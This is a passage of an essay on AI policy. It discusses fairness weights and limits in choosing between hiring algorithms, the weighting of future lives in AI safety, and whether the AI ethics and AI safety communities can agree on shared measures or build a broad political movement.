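Giving priority to the worse off differs from treating groups equally. A third system might wrongly reject 15% of the qualified people in both groups, 1,200 in A and 300 in B. Unlike system 2, it treats the groups equally, but it rejects 640 more people in group A and helps nobody in group B. Its score is 1,200 + 300w and system 2's is 560 + 300w, so it scores worse whatever w is. Many people would be glad that hurting one group just to match the other never improves the score. But someone who thinks unequal treatment in itself wrongs group B cannot express that belief by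 raising w.

### What no weight can express

Any finite weight also allows an employer to sacrifice group B if enough people in group A benefit. If w is 10, then 100 extra rejections in group B count as 1,000, and in a larger pool of applicants, sparing 1,001 people in group A would justify them. A higher finite weight still wouldn't capture the belief that every applicant has a right to a decision free of discrimination. An infinite weight wouldn't either, because then a single accidental rejection in group B would outweigh any number in group A.

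Limits work better than weights here. The employer could exclude any system whose error rates for qualified people differ by more than five percentage points between groups, then pick the remaining system with the lowest total. This would exclude System 2, since its rates are 7% and 15%. Nuclear power and aviation already combine risk estimates with firm limits in roughly this way, and someone in AI safety could add a limit on the chance of a catastrophe. But people would still have to agree on each limit, and they couldn't set any limit at zero risk, because every useful system has some chance of violating somebody's rights.

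Demeaning treatment is hard to fit into the formula for another reason. Suppose system 2 is worse for group B because it treats their dialect as a sign of low intelligence. The formula counts the 300 qualified people the system wrongly rejects, but the system also judges the 1,700 it accepts by the same insulting standard. An analyst could add a term for the insult to all 2,000, but she would then have to decide how many insults are as bad as one wrongful rejection, and a large enough reduction in harm elsewhere could justify insulting them.

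AI safety needs a weight of its own, for people who will exist only if humanity survives. Call it v, and let a person alive today count as 1. On Bostrom's cautious figures, a project that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million saves about 80 present lives in expectation and 100 million future ones. If the same money could repair a welfare system and save 1,000 people for certain, the repair is better only when:

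**1,000 > 80 + 100,000,000v**

That requires v to be below about 0.0000092. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's figures and gives a possible future life even a hundred-thousandth of the weight of a present one should therefore fund the project. People who disagree about whether w should be 2 or 3 might settle on 2.5, but there is no sensible midpoint between setting v at 1 and setting it at 0 on the grounds that only people who exist at some time can matter. The formula shows exactly where the two sides disagree, but they need some other argument to settle v.

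### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on theory

In 2021 the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed leaving such disputes unsettled. They argued that people focused on near-term concerns and those focused on long-term ones could cooperate on selected policies while keeping their own perspectives. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had observed that judges often agree on a verdict without agreeing on the principle behind it.

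The two fields could plausibly share a concept of harm for incident reporting. A researcher in AI ethics might want companies to report serious failures so that victims can seek redress, while an AI safety researcher might want the reports because a small loss of control may be an early sign of a larger one. One law could satisfy both if its definition of an incident includes both kinds of case.

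Wang thinks the word "safety" already makes this kind of cooperation possible. He calls it a boundary object, a term that different communities can share because they understand it only loosely. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for instance, used it to cover civil rights, biosecurity and disruption to work. But the looseness also hides conflicts. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) treated discrimination as a matter of safety, while California's SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

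Wang also worries that officials can use the word "safety" to justify policies that have other aims. American export controls on advanced chips are mostly about competition with China, but officials can present them as a safety measure because they limit who can train advanced models. Escalating the rivalry may increase existential risk as much as it reduces it, and Wang thinks people stop debating this trade-off once everyone calls the policy safety.

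*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent example of agreement. Three of the five co-authors expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, possibly through superintelligence. The other two, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, expect the effects to take decades. All five still agree that AI shouldn't control critical systems by itself, that developers should be transparent and undergo independent audits, and that governments need to be able to track what the industry is doing.

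This is encouraging, but the two sides differ mainly in their forecasts, so the article is weaker evidence that people with different values can agree. Agreement on a measure may also end when someone has to carry it out. An auditor who has one month with a new model can't test it thoroughly for both bias and help with weapons. The experts who wrote the EU's code of practice faced this problem when choosing which risks every company must assess.

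### A broad or a narrow movement?

Campaigners face a political version of the same choice. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes several factions in the argument that followed. Some want AI to advance as fast as possible, while part of President Trump's base fears that powerful AI corporations could undermine the economy. This second group might join a movement against harm from AI, but probably not because of Bostrom's arguments.

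In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) argues for a broad mandate that keeps unlikely catastrophes in view but emphasizes risks that people can already measure. Legislators could then act on failures they can observe, without first deciding whether superintelligence is coming. Experts in security, ethics and engineering would find their work recognized, and people with different moral views could all take part.

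In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend making society more resilient to catastrophes in general. They believe drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, whose main harms have been problems such as inequality.

AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast, rejects labeling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority. The objection is fair because a danger can be both unprecedented and large, but it doesn't show that a movement focused on that danger would get better laws.

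Some evidence suggests that warnings of extinction at least get attention. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, reports polling in which AI's importance to American voters rose as much in the week after Coxon's resignation as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. The same pollster found that 64% of voters thought AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival, but 80% thought it was likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years. These figures support a broad movement at least as well as a narrow one.

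Others suspect that companies issue the warnings to promote their products or distract from present harms. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that independent experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence that the worry is sincere, but the worry could still be mistaken, and laws based on it could be bad even if it is correct.

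AI safety campaigners disagree among themselves about how much public support to seek. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, they have historically worked mostly behind the scenes. A 2026 forum post, *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, objects that almost no major AI safety organization has tried to build coalitions. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people marched on Anthropic's office in March 2026.

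A coalition would have its own problems. A union might join to protect jobs, a civil rights group to stop discriminatory hiring tools, and an AI safety group to slow the training of the most advanced models. If the government offered only a law against discriminatory hiring tools, the civil rights group would want to accept, and the others would have used their influence to advance another group's priority.

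In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht suggests that safety advocates split into separate groups. One could work with politicians who are tough on crime and another with those who care about labor policy. Neither group would have to adopt the other's idea of harm, but their bills could still compete for the same few weeks of a legislature's time.
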